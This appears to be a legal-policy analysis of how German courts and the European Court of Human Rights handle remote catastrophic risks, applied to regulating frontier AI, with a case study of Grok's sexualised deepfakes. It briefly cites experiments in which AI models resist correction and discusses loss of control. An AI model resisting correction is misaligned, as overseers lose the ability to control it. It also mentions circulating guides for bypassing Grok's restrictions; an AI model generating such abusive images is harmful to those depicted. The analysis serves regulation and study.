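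The developer should also have reliable records of its training runs, including the computation spent on synthetic data, and an estimate of what the duties would cost. Zalando lacked the records to support its count, and Amazon offered no cost estimate. A year without incidents would help little, given how the judges treated Amazon's past checks. If the developer's terms of use forbid customers to use the model for cyberattacks or weapons, the Commission could cite them as a sign that the developer itself considers such misuse possible.

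## A fast breeder reactor and a particle collider: German courts on remote catastrophe

Pfizer sued because lawmakers had acted against an uncertain danger, but citizens can also sue because they think the state has done too little. Article 2(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, obliges the state to protect life as well as respect it, much as positive obligations do under the European Convention. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, applied this duty to a nuclear reactor in 1978 and to a particle collider in 2010. In both cases the feared disaster was enormous and its probability tiny or unknown.

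### A farm near a plutonium reactor

A fast breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, mainly in the form of plutonium, which is toxic and can be used in weapons. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a prototype breeder, the SNR-300, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked.

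A local court dismissed the claim, but the state's higher administrative court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the higher court thought the Act violated the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy to the extent that it let officials license fast breeders. It thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the constitutional court.

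The Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld the Atomic Energy Act. In the translated extracts of *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the court agreed that only parliament may decide whether the country uses nuclear power, because the decision has far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. But it ruled that parliament had already made this decision in the Act and did not also have to declare that it accepted the risks of breeders.

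Parliament could leave the safety details to others. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The judges compared this wording with two alternatives. A law based on "generally recognized technical rules" is easy to apply, since officials only have to find out what most practising engineers think, but it lags behind new technology. Referring to the "state of the art" avoids the delay but makes the facts harder to establish. The Act's reference to existing scientific knowledge goes further still. The judges described such open wording as "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought rigid rules would make people less safe.

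The AI Act combines a rigid rule, the compute threshold, with an open one, the Code of Practice's requirement that testing be at least state of the art. German reactor operators needed a licence, so an authority decided how much risk was acceptable before anyone built a reactor. Developers who follow the Code, however, decide this themselves and need no approval before a release. The reasoning in Kalkar therefore supports the Code's open wording less strongly, because the judges expected authorities and courts to work out what the open terms required.

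### Practical reason and residual risk

The judges also had to decide how safe a reactor must be, and they refused to demand absolute certainty. They reasoned that demanding it would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out licensing almost any technology. Lawmakers, they held, must instead rely on estimates guided by "practical reason". Any uncertainty beyond that threshold is inescapable, and all citizens must bear it as a burden of living in society. Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a leaflet from a pro-nuclear campaign group, quotes the passage in German.

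German lawyers call this remaining uncertainty residual risk, as distinct from a small risk that an authority finds convenient to ignore. The judges held that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the required probability falls as the type and consequences of the harm become more serious.

They gave no numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose an authority tolerates a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill ten people, which is an expected 0.01 deaths a year. For an accident that would kill 100,000 people, the same expected harm allows a yearly chance of only one in ten million:

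0.01 ÷ 100,000 = 10^-7

An authority that gives extra weight to catastrophes would set the limit lower still. The ruling does not determine how much lower, because the judges left the kind and extent of acceptable risk to the executive. The Federal Administrative Court later cited this part of Kalkar to limit its own review of reactor safety in a 1985 judgment on a planned plant at Wyhl, according to a claimants' brief about the Biblis nuclear plant published by the doctors' organisation IPPNW. A neighbour who thinks one in ten million is too high therefore has little chance of persuading a judge to substitute a different figure.

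### Parliament's duty to look again

The judges held that the constitution may require parliament to re-examine a decision like this one if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. Where reasonable doubts about safety are possible, every branch of the state must try to recognise dangers in time. The judges accepted that parliament had not yet fully studied the consequences of breeders, partly because the SNR-300 was only a prototype and a decision on large-scale use would not come before the 1990s.

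Parliament returned to the subject within months. The agenda in the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) lists the Kalkar reactor and a proposal for a commission of inquiry on 14 December 1978. Four years later, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) presented separate recommendations from the commission's majority and minority on starting up the reactor. Engineers finished building the SNR-300, but it never produced electricity, and the government abandoned it for political reasons in 1991, more than a decade after the judges had allowed it.

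The duty to look again also mattered after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, when parliament ordered eight German nuclear plants to close at once and the rest by the end of 2022. An ethics commission had found that the risks of nuclear power had not changed, only people's perception of them. The legal scholar Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, argues that this change in perception was reason enough for the phase-out, because parliament may reassess a known risk in the light of a catastrophe elsewhere. The constitutional court upheld most of the phase-out but found part of it incompatible with the right to property (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar*, 2016). A legal opinion on the website of Bavaria's environment ministry, the Bayerisches Umweltministerium, notes that parliament is free to choose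 for or against nuclear power but must protect life and health if it chooses to use it.

This duty is the most useful part of Kalkar for emergent risks, because it does not require anyone to identify the danger when the technology is new. But it is hard to enforce, since politicians have wide discretion to decide when a doubt has become serious enough. And because the duty comes from the German constitution, it would not by itself oblige the European Commission to update the compute threshold.

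### Suing Germany over black holes

In the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the Swiss-French border, CERN (the European Organisation for Nuclear Research) makes protons collide at nearly the speed of light. Some theories of gravity predicted that the collisions could create microscopic black holes, which most physicists expected to evaporate immediately. Physicists also had arguments for safety that did not depend on evaporation. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without damage, and certain dense stars could not exist if microscopic black holes destroyed celestial bodies. A safety report for CERN by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found no risk.

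A German woman living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, thought that in the worst case the collider would destroy the Earth in less than five years. CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states, so she sued Germany, one of its 20 members, to make the government press CERN to keep the collider's energy at levels that older accelerators had already used. Two administrative courts refused her urgent application, and she went to the Federal Constitutional Court.

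Other opponents had gone to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008, before the collider first started. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that the court refused to order a halt in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. According to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*, the court had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. An unexplained refusal of urgent measures is weak evidence of how the Convention applies to such a danger, so the German decision is the better guide.

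### What a warning must contain

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) did not dismiss the complaint as premature. It accepted that the collider would reach the disputed energy before an ordinary trial ended, and that the complainant would then permanently lose her rights if her fears came true.

Their general standard also seemed to favour her. The greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Science must have "practically excluded" a disaster of apocalyptic scale. If there is a comprehensible way for such a disaster to happen, and experts either discuss it or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the activity, it must stop.

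But the complainant first had to show that a danger existed at all. A warning that could oblige the state to act has to:

- deal with the arguments against it, instead of only demanding that the state disprove it
- reach an adequate technical level, at least in a science as advanced as physics
- avoid supporting assumptions that conflict with the field's established knowledge
- describe a chain of causes that others can check independently

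Her complaint failed on each point. She relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline. She also argued in a circle, citing the disasters she feared as evidence that the experiments were dangerous. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

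The government had less to prove. It had to gather the available knowledge, have experts assess the risk and consider every tenable scientific view, but it did not have to follow them all. It could rely on established science even though future research might correct it. According to the material before the court, the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most scientists who had studied the question thought the models had been refuted.

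### Why the end of the world did not lower the bar

The complainant's strongest point was the size of the harm, since even a poorly supported warning might seem to justify a delay if the Earth is at stake. The judges rejected this reasoning because it would let anyone stop any research project by inventing a sufficiently terrible consequence.

Johnson, an American law professor, provides figures that show the problem. Johnson values a year of human life at $129,000, assumes a steady population of six billion and gives the Earth another five billion years:

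$129,000 × (6 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = $3.87 × 10^24

Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all this is an expected loss of almost $4 trillion, whereas CERN's budget for 2008 was about $900 million. On a cost-benefit analysis, a judge who accepted almost any probability above zero would have to stop the collider. Johnson concludes that such an analysis helps little in this kind of case.

The judges avoided this result by treating probability and evidence separately. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, but the evidence needed to show that the danger exists stays the same. They distinguished Kalkar on this ground. In that case, everyone agreed that plutonium was deadly and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it, while in the collider case the existence of the danger was itself in dispute.

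### Who checks the experts?

Johnson wrote before the German decision but criticised the kind of deference it contains. Johnson argues that the scientific community escapes the rule of law if judges refuse to examine catastrophic risks because the science is difficult, but that frivolous objectors can manipulate judges who stop every project they cannot understand. Johnson proposes that judges assess the people and the process behind a safety claim. They would consider how new the underlying theory is, how likely the scientists are to have made mistakes, whether groupthink has affected them and whether they have an interest in the result.

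The courts had something to examine in the CERN case, because newer theory had undermined the 1999 reassurance that accelerators would not be powerful enough to make black holes in the foreseeable future. CERN's own theory division produced the 2008 safety report, and NBC News' *German court rules that collider won't destroy Earth* quotes the higher administrative court in Münster referring to CERN's safety reports when it rejected the woman's claim. The constitutional court did not admit her complaint that the government had adopted the majority view without checking it.

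Johnson did not conclude that a court should stop the collider. Any physicist could check the argument about cosmic rays, so the case for the collider's safety did not depend only on trust in CERN. Johnson's questions are more valuable where outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. They also need limits, because most new research involves untested theory and scientists who want it to succeed.

Kersten defends the legal framework but criticises how politicians use it. Kersten argues that a liberal society cannot demand freedom from all risk, because it also protects the freedoms of research, profession and property that produce new risks. But Kersten objects that once a risk counts as residual, politicians can stop talking about it. After Fukushima, parliament promised "absolute priority" for nuclear safety while letting reactors run for another decade. Kersten also argues that a state regulates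 a technology well only if it does not identify with that technology. The same concern applies to the collider, because Germany helped to fund CERN and also judged whether its experiment was safe.

### A similar claim about an AI model

Suppose a citizen asks a German court to make the government act against a new frontier model. How far the claim gets would depend on the danger:

| Feared harm | What the claimant could show | Closest case |
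|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospitals with the imagined flaw-finding model | Tests in which the model exploits real flaws | Kalkar, since the hazard exists and the dispute is about safeguards |
| Loss of control | Experiments in which models resist correction, and disagreement about what they mean | Neither |
| A harm that nobody has yet described | Nothing specific | The collider |

A claim based on speculation about the last kind of harm would fail, and it is hard to see how a court could decide such a claim or what it could order. The first claim would pass the initial test, but the claimant would still have to show that the government's protection was wholly inadequate.

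Loss of control is the difficult case because the collider decision can support either side. The judges required precautions if experts cannot fully rule out a catastrophe, and AI has no equivalent of the well-tested physics behind the cosmic-ray argument. No established theory lets engineers predict from a model's training everything it will do. But the judges also held that courts need not enforce unproven theories while reliable knowledge is missing, so a government could cite the lack of proof as a reason to wait. Requiring precautions fits the judges' standard for apocalyptic harm better, provided the claimant describes a mechanism and answers the main objections to it.

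Access to evidence is a further obstacle. CERN's critics could read the safety report and try to refute it, but someone who warns about a frontier model may need test results that only the developer and the AI Office have. A claimant could ask the court to hold the missing information against the state, as the Dutch judges did in the SyRI case. That case, however, concerned the state's own interference with private life, and a German court might not extend the approach to a private developer's secrets.

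These obstacles apply to a citizen who wants a court to force the state to act, but a regulator that wants to act has more freedom under the EU's precautionary principle. A developer could not cite the collider decision to avoid testing its model for loss of control, because the judges expected the state to look for dangers before anyone could prove them.

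## Climate, toxic waste and oil licences: the duty to prevent harm in Strasbourg

The German courts derived the state's duty to protect life from the German constitution. The European Court of Human Rights has developed a similar duty for all 46 member states of the Council of Europe, based on Article 2 of the Convention, which requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 8, which covers private and family life. To make these rights work in practice, the Court requires states to prevent some harms as well as avoid causing them. It has applied this positive obligation to a rubbish tip, climate change, toxic waste and oil exploration, but not yet to an AI model.

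### A rubbish tip in Istanbul

In the early 1970s the authorities in Istanbul began using a slope in the Ümraniye district as a rubbish tip. A slum grew up around it, and in 1988 Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there without permission. In May 1991 three experts reported to a Turkish court that the nearest homes stood 50 metres from the rubbish and that the tip had no system for collecting methane, a gas that can explode when it mixes with air. The prime minister's environment office urged the city council to correct the faults. The council instead opposed a local mayor's attempt to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and the rubbish buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

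In *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the duty to protect life covers "any activity, whether public or not", that may endanger life, and above all dangerous industrial activities. The court rejected the Turkish government's argument that if states had to answer for such accidents, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could amount to a violation of the right to life.

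The state must have rules that suit the activity and the level of risk to life. They must govern the activity's licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and require everyone involved to take practical precautions. The public has a right to information about the danger. The state also needs procedures for finding technical faults and human errors.

When the authorities know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, they have a more specific duty to take the measures necessary and sufficient to protect them, as long as this does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. Turkey breached this duty because the authorities had the experts' report and could have installed a gas-extraction system at reasonable cost. Merely warning the residents would not have been enough. The judges found a further violation because, after the explosion,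 a Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines of about €9.70 for negligence and did not address their responsibility for the deaths.

### Who may sue over climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison than Öneryıldız for risks from widely used technology, because it has countless sources and affects everyone to some degree. In Öneryıldız, the danger came from a single rubbish tip, and the applicant's house stood beside it.

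In 2016 more than 1,000 Swiss women of pensionable age formed the association KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz. They argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. The Swiss courts dismissed their case, finding that the women were not affected seriously enough (Wewerinke-Singh 2025, *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*). The association and four of its members then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

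Normally, only a victim of a violation can complain to the Strasbourg court, and nobody may challenge a policy simply in the public interest. In climate cases, the court requires individual applicants to show high-intensity exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women met these conditions.

The conditions for associations are easier to satisfy. An association must be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending the rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of those people would count as victims. KlimaSeniorinnen met these conditions, so it could bring a case that the four members who had applied individually could not.

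The Swiss government also argued that one small country's emissions make little difference to the climate. In answering, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished four questions about causation:

- whether emissions cause climate change
- whether climate change harms people's rights or puts them at risk
- whether a state's acts or omissions are linked to the harm or risk that particular people face
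- how much responsibility one state bears when many contribute

The judges held that it was enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". They did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had acted. Switzerland also could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries, because each state is responsible for its own share.

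The European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, and unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to justice (*Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024). States must set targets and a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and quantify how much they can still emit, for example through a national carbon budget. Switzerland had not quantified this and had missed its own target for 2020.

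Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented, called the majority's approach "judicial legislation" and argued that elected bodies should set climate policy. Wewerinke-Singh replies that the majority left the size of the cuts to the Swiss authorities. This answers much of the objection, since parliament still chooses the number it has to publish. But the majority did decide that climate policy must include a number, and the Convention does not mention the climate.

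### Toxic waste without proof of who fell ill from it

For more than thirty years, criminal groups in the countryside around Naples and Caserta offered businesses cheap waste disposal, then dumped, buried or burned the waste on private land. According to Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHR Judgment on the Land of Fires* (2025), the area is called Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires", after the columns of toxic smoke. About 2.9 million people live in the 90 municipalities officially listed as affected.

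Residents complained that Italy had failed to protect their lives. The judges found ample evidence that the authorities had known of the dumping since at least the early 1990s and of the burning since at least 2004. According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the authorities had also known of rising cancer and death rates.

It is very hard to prove that pollution caused one person's cancer, even when it has clearly caused some cancers. Suppose doctors would expect 1,000 cases in an area and find 1,200, and that pollution explains the whole difference:

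share of cases due to pollution = 200 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 17%

Two hundred of the 1,200 patients are ill because of the pollution, but each patient has only about a one-in-six chance of being among them. If every applicant had to prove the cause of their own illness, all of them would probably lose.

The judges avoided this result by asking about risk. *In the Land of Fires Italy has violated the right to life*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, reports that they found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life and treated it as imminent for everyone living in the 90 municipalities. Under their precautionary approach, scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular applicant did not release Italy from its duty. Heri (2025) calls this a risk-based approach to causality. The duty applied even though criminals, rather than the state or a licensed company,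 had created the danger.

In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*. This was a pilot judgment, in which the court uses individual cases to order a remedy for a widespread problem. Italy must adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform by 30 April 2027, two years after the judgment became final.

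The judges were much stricter about who could sue. They rejected the associations' applications by six votes to one, as the European Court of Human Rights announced, and declined to apply the conditions from the Swiss case. The Court had justified those conditions on the ground that climate change is a special case, a common concern of humankind whose burdens must be shared between generations. Several individuals also lost because they lived outside the listed municipalities. The judgment therefore depended partly on an official list, which has the same problem at its boundaries as any risk tier, because smoke and polluted water can cross from one municipality into another.

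### Oil licences and the duty to assess first

In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, Young Friends of the Earth and six individuals complained that Norway had not first properly assessed the effects on the climate, in particular the emissions from burning the exported oil and gas.

The companies later gave up all ten licences, and the government argued that the licensing decision would therefore cause no emissions. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) that this did not defeat the complaint. Companies in Norway cannot extract oil without first exploring for it, and the need for further permits does not break the link between exploration and extraction. The right to information about a hazard exists to prevent harm, so it cannot depend on whether the harm later occurs.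 The Court cited earlier cases in which Article 8 applied even though the danger had not been known when people were exposed to it.

They then set out a general duty. Before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that could harm people through climate change, it must ensure an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment, made in good faith and based on the best available science. For oil and gas projects, the authorities must at least:

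- estimate the greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad
- check whether the project is compatible with the state's national and international climate obligations
- consult an informed public while all options are still open

The judges agreed that Norway's assessment before the 2016 decision had not been fully comprehensive, but they unanimously found no violation. Under Norwegian law, a company with an exploration licence must later obtain approval for its plan to extract the oil, and the licence does not entitle it to that approval. Norway's Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse a plan if climate and environmental considerations require it, and the government had promised to assess emissions from burning the fuel before approving new plans. The judges were satisfied that the missing assessment could still take place in time.

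This conclusion depends heavily on how Norway behaves in future. The ministry had apparently approved several projects without assessing these emissions, and it can waive an assessment. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions told the court that the ministry had only ever refused two plans. The judges accepted that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of an assessment, but gave more weight to the recent legal safeguards.

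The six individuals failed the victim test from the Swiss case. Several had described anxiety or grief about the climate, but none supplied medical evidence. Heri and Jamali (2025) report in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the judges also rejected the claims about discrimination and Indigenous rights. The two organisations had standing. The judgment became final in January 2026.

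### Extending the duty to frontier models

The Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights describes a possible duty for states to act against foreseeable AI risks, and adds that they may have to pass specific laws and provide for sanctions, within their resources and capacities. It does not discuss frontier models or catastrophic risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Sancin, Kovič Dine et al., 2024) collects conference papers published as part of a Slovenian research project on AI and the state's duties under the right to life.

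Applying the four judgments to frontier models is therefore an extrapolation. It assumes that judges would regard the development or release of some models as a dangerous activity, which is more plausible for the imagined model that finds software flaws than for one that can only edit photographs. On that assumption, EU rules already match several of the Strasbourg requirements:

| Strasbourg requirement | Closest EU rule for frontier models |
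|---|---|
| Licensing | None; developers notify the Commission but do not need approval |
| Supervision | The AI Office can investigate developers and fine them |
| Finding faults and errors | Developers must evaluate models and report serious incidents |
| Assessment before authorisation | Developers assess systemic risks; under the Code of Practice, the report can arrive up to 15 business days after release |
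| Public information | Under the Code, developers publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

Licensing and public information are the weakest matches. A government could argue that strong supervision makes a licence unnecessary, and the judges might accept this as a choice of means. Keeping people uninformed would be harder to justify, because the judges in Öneryıldız particularly emphasised the public's right to information.

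### Who could bring a case, and against whom

Before any attack on a hospital, hardly any patient could show that the flaw-finding model exposed them to an especially high risk. After a fatal attack, a patient's relatives could sue much as Öneryıldız did, but their case would come too late to prevent the first disaster.

An association could sue earlier if the rule from the Swiss climate case applied. Stoyanova thinks the rule could matter in many other areas where harm has several causes that are hard to disentangle (*In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, 2025). AI seems to be one of them. An association could also argue that an irreversible catastrophe would burden future generations as well. But the Strasbourg court refused to extend the rule to toxic waste in Italy, so an AI case would probably fail on this point at present. National courts can be more generous,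 as the Dutch court was when it let organisations challenge SyRI.

Choosing a defendant is also difficult. The EU has not joined the Convention, so an applicant would have to sue a member state. But the AI Office, rather than any national authority, supervises general-purpose models. The state could argue that it had neither the information nor the legal power to act against the developer.

### What the state knew

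The Istanbul explosion was an easy case because a written report had predicted it. A test in which the flaw-finding model broke into a copy of a hospital network could serve as a similar warning, provided the government knew of the result. Developers who follow the Code send their results to the AI Office, and a national government may never see them. A government that tests models itself, as the United Kingdom does through its AI Security Institute, would find it harder to claim that it did not know. Avoiding such knowledge would be risky for other governments, since a state is also responsible for what it ought to have known.

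A claimant might fail to prove that loss of control over AI is a real and immediate risk, because experts still disagree about it. In the Swiss case, no government disputed the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the judges could treat the danger as an established fact.

The Norwegian case offers a more promising argument, because a state can have a duty to assess a hazard without proof that it will cause harm. That duty may even extend to emergent risks. A state could hardly violate the Convention by failing to stop something nobody could have foreseen, but it might if it let companies release powerful models without anyone checking for unexpected dangers. This argument goes beyond the judgment, which concerned climate change and an activity that the state itself had to authorise.

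### Whether a rule would have helped

Suppose a law requiring developers to vet their users would reduce the yearly chance of a fatal attack on a hospital from 1% to 0.6%. If an attack happens in a country without the law, the chance that the law would have prevented it is:

(1% − 0.6%) ÷ 1% = 40%

A claimant would lose if required to show that the law would probably have prevented the attack, but could succeed under the "real prospect" test. The judges have never said what percentage is enough to meet that test. The attacker's own guilt would not protect the state, because Italy was held responsible even though criminals caused the pollution there.

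Stoyanova criticises the judges in the Swiss case for setting out this test but not returning to it when they decided whether Switzerland had complied. Stoyanova argues that courts work out what a state must do by asking which omitted measure would have reduced the harm. Without that step, the state's obligations remain abstract. The criticism matters more for AI than for the climate, where lower emissions are known to reduce the danger. A court might rule that a state's framework for frontier models was inadequate without saying whether it needed better tests, stricter security or fewer releases, which would give the government little guidance on what to change.

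### State discretion and foreign developers

States have wide discretion over how they meet these duties, but in the Swiss case the judges could compare the country's policy with an international temperature goal and with its own target. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI risk, and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way they measure emissions. A court could therefore more easily fault a state for having no rules on dangerous models than for setting a compute threshold at 10^26 operations rather than 10^25.

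Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither country is bound by the Convention. Even within Europe, a state owes its duties mainly to people on its own territory. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court rejected a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. A patient in Germany would therefore find it hard to sue France for failing to supervise the French developer Mistral.

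The patient could sue Germany, which could not escape its own share of responsibility by blaming France or the United States. But Germany would only have to do what is in its power. It can require hospitals to secure their computers and help keep dangerous products off the European market, but it cannot make a company in California train its model differently or stop an attacker abroad from downloading a model.

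### When rights require risk regulation

In Öneryıldız the judges required regulations "geared to the special features of the activity", particularly the level of risk to human life. Risk tiers are one obvious way to do this, but a state may choose its own means. It could instead license each model separately or combine general safety duties with strict supervision. The right to life can therefore oblige a state to regulate risk, and judges can examine whether its rules protect people well enough.

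This means rights-based and risk-tiered regulation conflict less than supposed, but they still conflict in some cases. An order to scan every user's prompts, for example, might protect life but would still have to pass the proportionality test. The duty to regulate also does not determine where lawmakers should put a threshold.

Following the AI Act would not automatically satisfy the Convention either. Wewerinke-Singh points out that meeting EU climate standards does not necessarily protect a member state, as the Netherlands found in the Urgenda case. States may be in a stronger position on frontier models, because the Act leaves them little room to add duties of their own. Where EU law gives a state no discretion, the Strasbourg court normally presumes that the state has respected the Convention, unless the protection of rights was manifestly deficient.

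Enforcement would matter as much as the design of the tiers. In 1993 Turkey had safety regulations for rubbish tips, including a requirement for a system to release gas safely. The judges found a violation because the tip operated in breach of those regulations and there was no coherent system of supervision to enforce them. Detailed duties for frontier developers could fail in the same way if the authority receiving their reports has too few specialists to check them.

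## Grok's sexualised images and the ban added in 2026

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Grok works inside the social network X, so users could alter a photograph of a real person by giving it the picture and a few words of instruction. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users made sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors from ordinary photos posted online.

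The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. That is an average of about 190 a minute:

3,000,000 ÷ (11 × 24 × 60) ≈ 189

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats 23,000 as a minimum, but the group extrapolated it from a sample, so the true number could be lower or higher. The larger figure also isn't a count of victims, since some users may have altered pictures of themselves or of invented people.

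The AI Act's list of banned practices omitted this harm, although it was foreseeable. Websites that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gave sexual images of children and non-consenting adults as an example of a risk to consider. Grok brought the same ability to a very large social network. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. The case therefore shows how the law handles a known harm that its categories omit, but it is weaker evidence of how the law would handle dangers that nobody has imagined.

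### From the first images to the ban

X at first blamed its users. Its safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors on 7 January. xAI announced technical restrictions later that month.

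The table counts days from 1 January 2026, which slightly understates each interval because the images began in late December.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok | 7 |
| Mid-January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation | About 11 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens proceedings against X under the DSA | 25 |
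| 17 February | Ireland's data protection authority opens an inquiry under the GDPR | 47 |
| 10 March | Press reports that EU governments have added a ban to their draft position on the AI Act | 68 |
| 26 March | The Amsterdam District Court orders xAI and X to stop producing such images in the Netherlands | 84 |
| 8 May | Press reports a provisional deal between Parliament and Council | 127 |
| 27 July | The amended AI Act enters into force | 207 |
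| 2 December | The ban starts to apply | 335 |

The first order came within about a week but only required evidence to be preserved. The Amsterdam order, which restricted what Grok could produce, took twelve weeks. It followed a lawsuit by Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, and carried a penalty of €100,000 a day. The binding ban took eleven months.

None of this settled who is responsible for the original images. The Commission's DSA case was still open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

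The January restrictions did not remove all the images. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. In its filing for a stock market listing, Musk's company SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

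Lawsuits in the United States have targeted both a Grok user and Musk's companies. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such lawsuit against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In November, several people sued over naked images that they allege Grok made from their childhood photographs (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). Two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*).

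### Why the original tiers did not stop it

The AI Act's first bans had applied since February 2025, but none of them covered sexual images. An image generator for the general public also falls outside the eight areas on the list of high-risk uses. The transparency duties would not have helped much even if they had applied in January 2026, because strangers would still have seen the person undressed in a picture labelled as fake.

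The duties for models with systemic risk offered a better chance, if Grok's underlying model belonged to that class. But sexual images are not among the Code's four compulsory risks, and xAI could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, since much smaller image generators can also undress people in photos. The Commission also could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

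### The laws that already applied

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA already obliged X to assess and reduce systemic risks from its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). A very large platform must also assess a new function before launch if it would critically change the platform's risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists both duties among the matters under investigation, along with gender-based violence and harm to users' physical and mental well-being.

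Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to X, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because the corporate and technical links between the two services make Grok either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X broke an existing duty to assess Grok, and that assessment could have revealed the problem before launch.

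Data protection law also covered the images, because altering a photograph of an identifiable person counts as processing personal data. A company's legitimate interest seems unlikely to outweigh the interests of someone whom its software depicts undressed without their consent.

Criminal law applied to some of the users. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish the production and distribution of child sexual abuse material. A 2024 directive also classified the non-consensual sharing of intimate deepfakes as a crime, according to Newswav's *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualized deepfakes*, but member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

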